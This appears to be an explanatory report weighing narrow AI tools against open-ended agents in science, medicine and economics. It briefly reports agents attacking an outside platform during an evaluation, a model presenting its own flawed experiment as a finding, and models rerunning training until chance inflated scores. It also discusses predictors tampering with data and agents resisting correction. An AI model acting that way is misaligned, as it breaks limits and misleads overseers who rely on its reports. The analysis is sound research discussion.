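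A flow chart fails when nobody can list the subgoals beforehand. A health officer investigating food poisoning may end up tracing a lettuce supplier abroad or persuading a frightened cook to talk, steps that nobody would have put on the chart. In Go, by contrast, a player always chooses among at most 361 points. AlphaGo could deal with more positions than any chart could hold, but it never had to invent a new kind of move.

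Investigations are also long, and small errors add up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), so it must be able to notice and repair its own errors. AI agents have improved very quickly at long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the best models had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of about an hour, and by November 2026 public models had reached that rate on tasks of up to 27 hours. However, these are mostly software tasks with answers that someone can check, so the results are weak evidence about work that requires judgement.

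The outbreak investigation has no single score for success, either. The officer should find the source quickly, collect evidence that would stand up in court and avoid ruining an innocent restaurant. If one number captured all of this, a program could try thousands of approaches and keep the best. Because no such number exists, somebody has to keep judging which results matter and whether the work is finished.

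Many tasks show only some of these signs. For example, a mathematician may not know in advance which steps a long proof will need, but a computer can check the finished proof.

### Needing an agent, or only preferring one

The town doesn't need an AI agent to find the bad lettuce. A health officer with good software, such as a program that matches bacteria from different patients, can do it. Whether people can direct a tool in this way depends largely on how many decisions they would have to make:

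person's time = number of decisions × time per decision

A person can make twenty decisions, at five minutes each, in less than two hours. No person could have issued commands as fast as DeepMind's plasma controller did, though its job was narrow.

Often an agent's only advantage is that it is faster or cheaper. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that researchers give agents literature searches, database queries and routine analyses, which the agents finish in minutes instead of hours or days. Most of those researchers could do the same work with a search engine and more time. Many scientists lack the programming skills to build the software they need, but they could hire a programmer.

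An AI with open-ended agency is strictly necessary only for tasks that are open-ended and also too fast or too large for people to direct. Defending a computer network against thousands of AI attackers might be such a task. Most science has no such deadline, so people could do it with tools, but it would take longer, and patients die while they wait for a cure.

### AlphaFold's place in a research project

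Andrea Pauli's work on Bouncer, the zebrafish egg protein, shows which parts of a project a predictor can do:

| Stage | Pauli's project | AlphaFold's part |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a question** | How does Bouncer recognise sperm? | None |
| **Gathering data** | Finding the shapes of sperm proteins | Predicted them |
| **Interpreting** | Suspecting that three sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer | Supplied the main clue |
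| **Experimenting** | Testing the idea in the laboratory | None |
| **Revising** | Deciding what the results mean for the next question | None |

The order of the stages varies. Here the interpretation came first and the experiments tested it, whereas a crystallographer begins with X-ray data and uses AlphaFold's prediction to interpret them. In both cases AlphaFold performs a well-defined step within a longer process that researchers direct. AlphaFold is quick enough that researchers can return to it as often as they like.

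### Fourteen tasks of medical scientists

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US survey of occupations. It judged that six of them need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic or mathematics. The six are standardising doses and procedures, teaching, writing papers, applying for grants, conferring with health officials and advising doctors. The other eight include planning studies, preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely.

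The six tasks account for 437 of the 1,092 total importance points in the survey, or 40 per cent, which is close to their 43 per cent share of the list. The scores therefore don't support the conclusion that reasoning matters least in the most important tasks, even though only one of the five most important is among the six.

Epoch's labels were guesses, and some are debatable. Conferring with health officials to develop safety programmes, for instance, could involve months of negotiation. Epoch also had GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found much the same pattern. A language model's labels are also guesses, so the second exercise adds more breadth than reliability.

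A task can need more than reasoning without needing open-ended agency. Three of the eight remaining tasks are mainly physical: following safety procedures, preparing samples and operating equipment such as electron microscopes. A robot might do these by following fixed instructions. The other five are investigations, such as finding out how a disease spreads, and they resemble the health officer's problem. By this count, which is also a matter of judgement, about a third of the list needs open-ended agency, including the part of the job that most people mean by "research".

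### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The most famous result from AI agents so far is in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach unlimited speed in finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that it can, if a suitable smooth external force acts on the fluid.

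OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September, using an unreleased model. In the group that succeeded, about 10,000 agents worked at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another, and they had a proof after about 88 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars".

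People made several of the large decisions. They chose the problems, and asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new solution. The researchers also used a coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them to the other groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but "under [the mathematicians'] direction", which seems fair.

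Nobody could have approved each step, though. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years, to read them all.

This doesn't prove that the problem required agents, because mathematicians with good tools might have found a proof in far fewer steps. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had earlier seen that an outside force might make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement and used Anthropic's language models to sort through the possibilities. On 15 August they proved that the frictionless equations can break down under an outside force. OpenAI's agents proved a different version, with no outside force, so the speed of the two efforts can't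 be compared cleanly. But the two efforts suggest that people using language models were making real progress on this family of problems, and that agents may have saved years rather than done something otherwise impossible.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

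The Navier–Stokes work also involved less than full open-ended agency. The agents chose their own subgoals over a long effort, but they worked in an isolated environment on a precisely stated theorem, and a computer could check the result. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked an outside platform during an earlier evaluation. Still, agents working on a theorem in isolation need much less freedom than agents running a company or a hospital.

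### A system that orders medical tests

Diagnosis is a good case for separating the need for step-by-step decisions from the need for an agent. A doctor rarely has all the relevant facts at the start, and each answer affects what is worth asking next. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works the same way. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026), an orchestrator program runs a simulated panel of clinical experts, which chooses what to ask the patient and which examinations and tests to order. Its members propose diagnoses and challenge each other's, and the system weighs what each test would probably reveal against its price.

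Microsoft tested the system on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and separately on records from American emergency departments. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| **Journal cases** | 83% correct | 22% without reference materials, 36% with textbooks and internet search |
| **Emergency cases** | 80% correct | 47% |

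The system also avoided unnecessary tests, which cut the estimated cost of a diagnosis to between a third and a half of what it would be with existing systems.

The comparison favours the system because the doctors were generalists, and a hospital would normally send such hard journal cases to specialists or a team. The score on those cases has hardly changed since June 2025, when *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported up to 85 per cent for an early version. The emergency cases are probably more relevant to ordinary medicine, and the gap there is smaller but still large. The whole test was a simulation, as *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out, so it did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

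In the simulation, the system chose every question and test itself, but doctors had already examined the real patients, diagnosed them and written up the cases. In a hospital, a doctor could approve each test before ordering it, since one patient needs perhaps a few dozen decisions, spread over hours or days. Microsoft presents the system as an aid to clinicians. A tool that recommends the next test and leaves the decision to a doctor therefore seems able to provide most of the benefit, except in places with no doctor to ask.

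### Agents that use AlphaFold as an instrument

In *Nature* in 2025, Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described the Virtual Lab, in which several copies of a language model played the members of a research team. One acted as the lead scientist, others acted as specialists in fields such as immunology, and another criticised their ideas. The human researchers asked the team to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

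The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones. They chose a protein language model to suggest plausible mutations, a version of AlphaFold to predict how each modified nanobody would fit against the virus, and a physics-based program called Rosetta to estimate how tightly it would bind. They then wrote code to combine the three scores and keep the best candidates over several rounds. The human researchers had 92 designs made and tested. Two of them bound better to a recent variant and still bound to the original virus.

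People wrote only about 1 per cent of the words in the team's discussions, but their share of the work was larger because they chose the goal and did the laboratory work. Swanson and colleagues had no comparison team of biologists using the same three programs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the agents found anything the biologists would have missed. Open-ended agency mattered mainly while the agents were designing the procedure. Once written, it was an ordinary design loop that a person could have run.

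Google DeepMind gives two examples of work with its research agent, Co-Scientist. In one, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics, but had not published the answer. Co-Scientist produced five possible explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. The result is impressive, but it had no added benefit because Penadés's team already knew the answer.

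In the other example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two drugs and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's worked in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. With so few drugs, luck could easily explain the difference. If the two lists had been equally good, the chance that both successful drugs would be among Co-Scientist's three was

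⅗ × ²⁄₄ = 0.3

or 30 per cent. The two drugs are still useful leads, whoever was better at choosing.

### How well agents do open-ended work

A task may need open-ended agency that current AI can't supply well. The best recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent of the requirements on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent, although the two score about equally on Epoch's index of standard tests. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In one partial success, two Claude models matched a contractor,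 though not an employee, at analysing a data centre.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one such failure from an October round of the same test. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have checked whether the experiment was at fault. In general, the models taking the test did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement.

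These are small tests of one organisation's work, and the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Progress is also fast. Fable 5.2's predecessor averaged 65 per cent in October, and Epoch dropped one chart-making task because that model could already do it acceptably most of the time. A score of 82 per cent may still save much labour, but somebody has to find and fix the other 18 per cent.

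Epoch has also tested whether agents can carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train language models. They compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, the better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved none.

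Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make research safe to automate by attaching a score to it, because the project's numerical score only measured progress if the researcher reported it honestly.

The pattern is similar for paid work outside research. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 per cent at the benchmark's release to 15.8 per cent with Fable 5. Newer models have replaced Fable 5, so the current figure is probably higher.

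### Hard problems that yielded to bounded search

People have often been wrong about which tasks need a broad, flexible mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer talking about poetry to playing. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion.

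Deep Blue used bounded search, in which people decide beforehand what kind of candidates to consider, a program tries many of them, and an automatic check determines which are best. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, applied bounded search to mathematical proofs. A person first translates the problem into the formal language Lean. A neural network then proposes a next step, and Lean rejects it or accepts it and shows what remains to be proved. AlphaProof searches through many sequences of steps until it finds one that leaves nothing to prove. It trained by attempting about 80 million problems that another program had translated into Lean, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

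At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, solved a fourth. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some of AlphaProof's solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Even so, a system that could only write proofs in the formal language Lean solved problems that had seemed to require human insight.

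AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms. A user supplies a problem as code and a way to score solutions. Language models propose changes to the code, and the system runs the new versions and starts the next round from those that score highest. One of its first results was a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of numbers. The school method needs 4³ = 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice brings the 4-by-4 case down to 7² = 49. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. Anyone can confirm the result by expanding the algebra.

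Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve has since helped design Google's computer chips and solve open problems in mathematics. The company calls AlphaEvolve an agent, and it does run unattended and select candidate programs by their scores. But the user sets the goal and the scoring method, and the system doesn't decide to work on something else. AlphaEvolve is therefore evidence that some very hard problems don't need open-ended agency. It is much weaker evidence that narrow systems can solve them, because general-purpose language models write its candidates.

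General systems have also caught up in mathematics. In 2025, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. AlphaProof showed that specialised search can solve such problems, but not that it is the best way to solve them.

Bounded search depends on a fast and reliable checker, and few fields have one as good as Lean. In materials science, Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve's best candidates as leads that someone must still make and measure. Agents have the same problem. An agent can propose a gene that might reverse ageing in cells, but the cells take as long to grow as before. As agents produce ideas faster, the wait for laboratory tests will probably get longer. A better checker can therefore let people get results from bounded search that once seemed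 to need an agent, and also help them catch an agent's mistakes.

Sorting tasks in this way gives a provisional answer, since a new dataset or a new checker can move a task up the table:

| Task | Kind of work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting a protein's structure** | Prediction | There is usually one main answer, and nothing needs to happen between question and answer |
| **Forecasting the weather or the start of the monsoon** | Prediction | The records show what happened, and people decide what to do |
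| **Designing a molecule to bind to a chosen protein** | Bounded search | A program can score each candidate, though a laboratory must confirm the best |
| **Finding a faster algorithm** | Bounded search | A computer can run and score every version |
| **Proving an Olympiad problem** | Bounded search | Lean checks each step |
| **Proving a famous open conjecture** | Bounded search or open-ended agency | Lean can check the proof, but nobody can list the subgoals beforehand |
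| **Diagnosing a patient** | Bounded search, if a doctor approves each test | Each step depends on the last, but the available tests are known |
| **Inventing a better way to train AI** | Open-ended agency | A score exists, but a researcher can inflate it |
| **Tracing the source of an outbreak** | Open-ended agency | Each discovery can create a new kind of task |
| **Choosing which question to study** | Open-ended agency | No score defines a good question |
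| **Taking a drug from first idea to approval** | Open-ended agency | The work takes years, and unexpected results keep changing the plan |

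## How much of AI's benefit could be had without agents?

People can keep supplying the open-ended agency and use AI for the steps in between. The replacement claim is that narrow systems, used this way, could provide most of the benefits people hope to get from general agents. Few people defend exactly this claim. Anthony Aguirre would add general systems that answer questions, the engineer Eric Drexler would add a huge range of specialised services, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a general predictor that never acts.

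### Aguirre's case for tools

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would let companies build systems with one of these properties, would want great care taken with systems that have two, and would prohibit any that match or exceed the best people on all three. This would still allow narrow systems, general "oracles" that only answer questions, and general systems of no more than human ability. Governments would enforce the prohibition by limiting computing power and making developers strictly liable for harm done by the most dangerous systems.

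In a chapter on the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that such tools could provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He reasons that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, so it needs software that makes them more productive, not a data centre full of artificial ones. If a tool does act on its own, its developer would have to state the probability of a failure and justify that figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields.

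Aguirre admits that cures would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can reverse a decision to wait. If general AI has some enormous benefit that tools can't match, people can still build it once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will share in the benefit. If they build it too early and lose control, they may not get a second chance. He was still making this argument in May 2026, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026).

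The idea has some support among specialists. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies future technologies, interviewed 13 people, including Aguirre, for a scenario about tool AI. Nearly all preferred such a future, at least in the near term, though an organiser of the project said people mostly saw it as an interim solution. Thirteen invited experts are hardly a representative sample, and preferring tools is different from wanting to ban agents. In a survey that one commenter on the project had run on the same forum, only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents.

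### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a large collection of bounded services could be as general as a single general system such as Karnofsky's tool-AGI, so nobody needs one.

His example of a bounded service is translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. More knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has might improve its translations, but would not lead it to pursue plans of its own. Training that rewarded both quality and efficiency would discourage any computation beyond the translation.

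A fixed set of services would soon be given a task that none of them could do, so Drexler includes a service that develops new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software that detects a rare eye disease. One service would turn the request into a specification, another would train a network on suitable images, and a third, built separately, would search for images that make the network fail. The hospital would get a narrow system, and no service would need a goal beyond its own step. Drexler concludes that self-improving general agents "offer no compelling value", since the services could do anything such agents could.

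This conclusion allows for some agents. Drexler counts agents with bounded tasks as services, so a coding agent that writes one program and stops would fit his plan. He argues against the single agent with open-ended goals. He also says that no clear boundary separates safe services from unsafe agents, that the services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that someone will probably build them unless others actively prevent it.

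Developers have since moved towards general models. Those that Epoch AI tested on its staff's work can write code, analyse data and draft reports, tasks for which Drexler would have expected separate products. Companies also have an incentive to turn tools into agents, because customers will usually pay more for finished work than for advice.

### A scientist that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. The paper divides agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, very little ability to affect the world, and no goals.

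It would have two components. A *world model* would propose theories that explain the available data, and an *inference machine* would use those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. The weight of each theory would depend on how well it fits the data and how short it is:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × ½^(length in bits)

The answer to a question would be the average of what the theories predict, using these weights. Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the data equally well, but the second takes three more bits to state. The first then gets 8/9 of the weight and the second 1/9. If the first theory implies a 1 per cent chance that the drug damages a patient's liver and the second implies 50 per cent, the system reports:

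8/9 × 0.01 + 1/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.064

or about 6 per cent. A system that simply chose the better theory would have reported 1 per cent, and a doctor might have ignored the risk.

Today's language models learn to imitate what people write, including their lies and ambitions. A Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the drug is safe" as an observation to explain. The drug's safety is one possible explanation, and the writer's wish to sell it is another. The system would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for the system to pursue a plan.

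A system with no plan could still influence people through its predictions. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, frightened customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if it forecasts that the bank will survive, the bank may survive. Either forecast would turn out to be right, so scoring forecasts only for accuracy would not determine which one the system should give. Bengio and colleagues would ask for the probability of failure in an imagined world where nobody sees the forecast. This removes the choice, though the answer may be wrong for the real world, where people do see it.

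### What LawZero has built

Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build the system but has so far published mostly theory. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), a team led by Bengio presents a mathematical argument that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain conditions hold. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the reasoning. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. Training would penalise the resulting errors and would never reward an answer for its consequences. AlphaFold's training did not reward predictions for their consequences either.

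The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor as a component. LawZero is itself researching such agents. It plans to control their actions with separate code that people can inspect, and to add a safety check that withholds risky answers.

No finished Scientist AI appears to exist. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA. LawZero needs this computing power to train and evaluate the core components at scale. Scaling is a serious difficulty. When Bengio and colleagues made their proposal, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories that came from particular fields and were short enough for a small neural network to write. Counting on the benefits of a Scientist AI would be unwise until someone has shown that the methods work for theories about the world in general.

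### Does choosing experiments bring agency back?

A scientist also has to decide which experiment to do next, and this looks like the kind of choice that agents make. Bengio and colleagues think a predictor can handle it by calculating how much each experiment would probably teach:

information gain = uncertainty about the theories now − expected uncertainty after the result

Suppose two theories are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. One experiment would give a positive result with probability 0.9 if theory A is true and 0.1 if theory B is, so its information gain is 0.53 bits. A second experiment, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, gains only 0.007 bits, because each result is almost equally likely under both theories. The system would therefore be far more likely to suggest the first experiment, and people would decide whether to do it.

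Generating experiments does bring back a little agency. Like the design loops that search for molecules, and unlike AlphaFold, an experiment generator favours outputs for their expected effects, in this case on what people know. Bengio and colleagues warn that a strong search for information might find ways to tamper with the source of the data. They propose excluding experiments that do this from the search and having a second copy of the system check the suggestions for harm.

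Much more agency returns if no person decides whether to test the system's suggestions. A laboratory could connect the generator to robots, feed each result back automatically and let the cycle run for months. The combined system would pursue knowledge over many steps, even though the predictor inside it still only made predictions. Bengio and colleagues warn that anyone could turn their system into an agent in much the same way, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting back what happened.

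In many sciences, having a person approve each experiment would add little delay. If an experiment on cells takes two weeks, an hour for approval adds about 0.3 per cent to the time. In mathematics or software, where a test may take less than a second, waiting an hour for approval of each one would cancel most of the benefit of automation.

### Barnett's objection

The researcher Matthew Barnett rejects the idea that society can get AI's benefits without agents. His *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) defends faster AI development for the sake of people alive today. When a commenter suggested speeding up systems like AlphaFold while slowing down language models, he replied that AlphaFold will do much less for health than "general-purpose digital agents that can substitute for human workers".

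One of his reasons is that medical progress depends on more than medical research. More research spending in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners need liquid helium and nobody had built the large plants that produce it. Similarly, he expects that better medical AI alone would not cure cancer or reverse ageing. Someone also has to manufacture, distribute and deliver the treatments, and agents could help with all three.

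So far, AlphaFold has encouraged basic research without any clear rise in early drug work, which is consistent with this view. Barnett's claim about agents is still a forecast, because agents have not yet transformed health either.

Barnett's more fundamental objection is that what makes agents useful also makes them risky, so nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful. This is persuasive for some work, such as running a drug trial. An agent that could do this by itself would have to spend money, persuade hospitals to take part and find ways around unexpected obstacles, and an agent with bad goals could use the same skills to do harm.

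But danger also depends on an agent's goals and on what it can access, and developers can restrict that access without losing all of the agent's usefulness. How much they lose depends on the task. Requiring a person to approve each step would make a diagnostic system only slightly less useful, but it would have severely hampered the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations.

### Research and economic growth

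In the Epoch AI article that also reviewed medical scientists' tasks, Barnett and Ege Erdil estimated how much of the growth in US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, came from research and development. Part of this growth comes from giving workers more equipment. Most of the rest is what economists call *total factor productivity* growth, meaning extra output that more labour and capital don't explain. It averaged about 0.8 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, while labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year.

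| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| **Private research** | 0.2, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| **Public research** | 0.2, from a study that credits it with a quarter of the 0.8 |
| **Total** | 0.4 |

0.4 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 21 per cent

Research therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary jobs across the economy, not from speeding up science.

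One reply is that productivity figures miss much of the value of better health. Suppose a new drug gives a million retired people an extra healthy year each, at $1,000 per person. It adds $1 billion in sales and almost nothing to output per hour of work. If each person values the year at $100,000, the benefit is $100 billion. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones have argued that as people get richer, they value extra years of life more relative to extra goods, which makes this omission more serious over time. But the figures also miss much of the value of nursing and of getting medicines to patients, so better accounting would not favour research alone.

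Another reply is that the estimate undercounts the spillovers of research, the benefits that reach people who did not pay for it. Erdil and Barnett consider this objection but doubt that research explains most of the growth in total factor productivity, because many other things affect it, such as management and learning on the job. Even if research explained all of that growth, it would account for 0.8 ÷ 1.9, or 42 per cent, of labour productivity growth.

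That estimate may still be too low, since firms can buy better machines only after someone has invented them. Additional capital contributed about half of labour productivity growth, or roughly 0.95 percentage points a year. If half of that contribution also depended on earlier research, the share of growth that depended on research would be (0.8 + 0.475) ÷ 1.9, or 67 per cent. Crediting half of capital's contribution to research is only a guess, but it shows how much the answer depends on what one credits to research.

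A larger problem with using any of these figures against tools is that they compare research with the rest of the economy, while the replacement claim is about tools versus agents. Agents can do research, and narrow systems can be valuable outside it, as weather forecasts are to farmers. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that if the US had automated no new tasks after 1950, essentially all the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. This supports Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on broad automation. But most of the machines responsible, such as combine harvesters that each replaced dozens of farm workers, had no goals. It remains open whether such machines could also take over the jobs that people still do.

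### Bottlenecks

A simple formula shows why a brilliant tool can have a modest effect. If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [ (1 − p) + p ÷ s ]

Here it is for an imaginary project that would otherwise take ten years:

| What AI speeds up | Calculation | Speed-up | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 per cent of the project, made instant** | 1 ÷ 0.9 | 1.11 times | 9 years |
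| **Half of it, made ten times faster** | 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) | 1.82 times | 5.5 years |
| **90 per cent of it, made ten times faster** | 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09) | 5.3 times | 1.9 years |

A tool that instantly did a tenth of the work in a ten-year project would save one year, and any further saving would have to come from AI helping with more of the project. Drexler's plan could cover more of it than a few famous systems can. If twenty narrow services each made a different 3 per cent of the project ten times faster, they would cover 60 per cent of it and more than double its speed (1 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2.2). General agents might cover even more, especially the coordination between steps, and this is the best argument for them.

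Bottlenecks limit the gains from agents too. If clinical trials took six years of a ten-year project and agents made everything else instant, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast. Agents might find patients and complete the paperwork sooner, but a trial measuring whether a cancer returns within three years would still have to follow patients for that long.

The formula measures how long one project takes but not its chance of success, so it leaves out one way narrow tools could do far better. A tool that raised the success rate of new drugs from one in ten to two in ten would double the number of new medicines from the same number of trials, even if no trial finished sooner. This task calls for a predictor rather than an agent, though good data for it are scarce.

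Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, the tasks still done by people limit output even when machines do most of the others very well. Automation accelerates growth, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. They call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated. The model also relies on history, which could be a poor guide if agents keep improving as fast as they have recently. If the model is roughly right, though, delaying agents by a few years would reduce output less than their supporters fear.

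The replacement claim therefore looks false for narrow systems alone, at least while they cover only a few steps of most projects. It is more plausible for a wide range of narrow services combined with a general question-answering system, but nobody has yet tried to run a large part of science or industry that way.

### The cost of delay

If tools provide less benefit than agents would, choosing tools means some people will die who might have lived. Barnett would accept a one-year delay to AI if it reduced the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point. He says nearly a billion people whom faster progress might have saved would die in those ten years.

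*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year and 620 million in a decade. These figures seem too high as estimates of the lives that would be lost by doing without agents, because advanced AI would not have prevented all of these deaths and tools might have prevented some of them.

These numbers allow a rough comparison. With eight billion people alive, a delay of one year saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than:

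62 million × a ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.78 × a percentage points

where a is the share of deaths that agents would have prevented and tools would not.

| Share of deaths that only agents would prevent (a) | Reduction in risk that justifies one year's delay | Reduction that justifies ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.78 points | 7.8 points |
| **Half** | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| **One tenth** | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |

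Barnett's ten-year delay for one point is not worthwhile in the first two rows and barely worthwhile in the third. The better the tools are, the less we lose by waiting, so the replacement claim matters even if it is only partly true. Since agents would not end most deaths in their first year, the value of a is probably well below one at the start.

Bostrom's own calculation counts years of life. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when:

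(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This striking result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 extra years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but Aguirre does not insist that the technology never be launched. When Bostrom assumes that safety research during a delay reduces the risk, the best wait is usually at most a few years, though it can be much longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In many cases he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he stressed that a complete answer would have to include other important factors.

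One of those factors is future generations. Bostrom considers only people alive today, though he argued in earlier work that if future people count too, even very long delays could be justified by a lower risk of extinction. Barnett replies that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so the future would not be empty, but this is little comfort to anyone who values a human future. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, disagrees with Bostrom for reasons that don't depend on future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

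The two sides disagree most about whether waiting would make AI safer. Barnett thinks it would hardly help, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer as wide use revealed faults that people could fix. Aguirre wants the science and the institutions in place first, since a fault in a superhuman agent might leave nobody able to fix it. Wide use is a good way to find errors that users notice and survive, such as the fault in AlphaFold's database, but a poor way to find out whether an agent will resist correction once it can.

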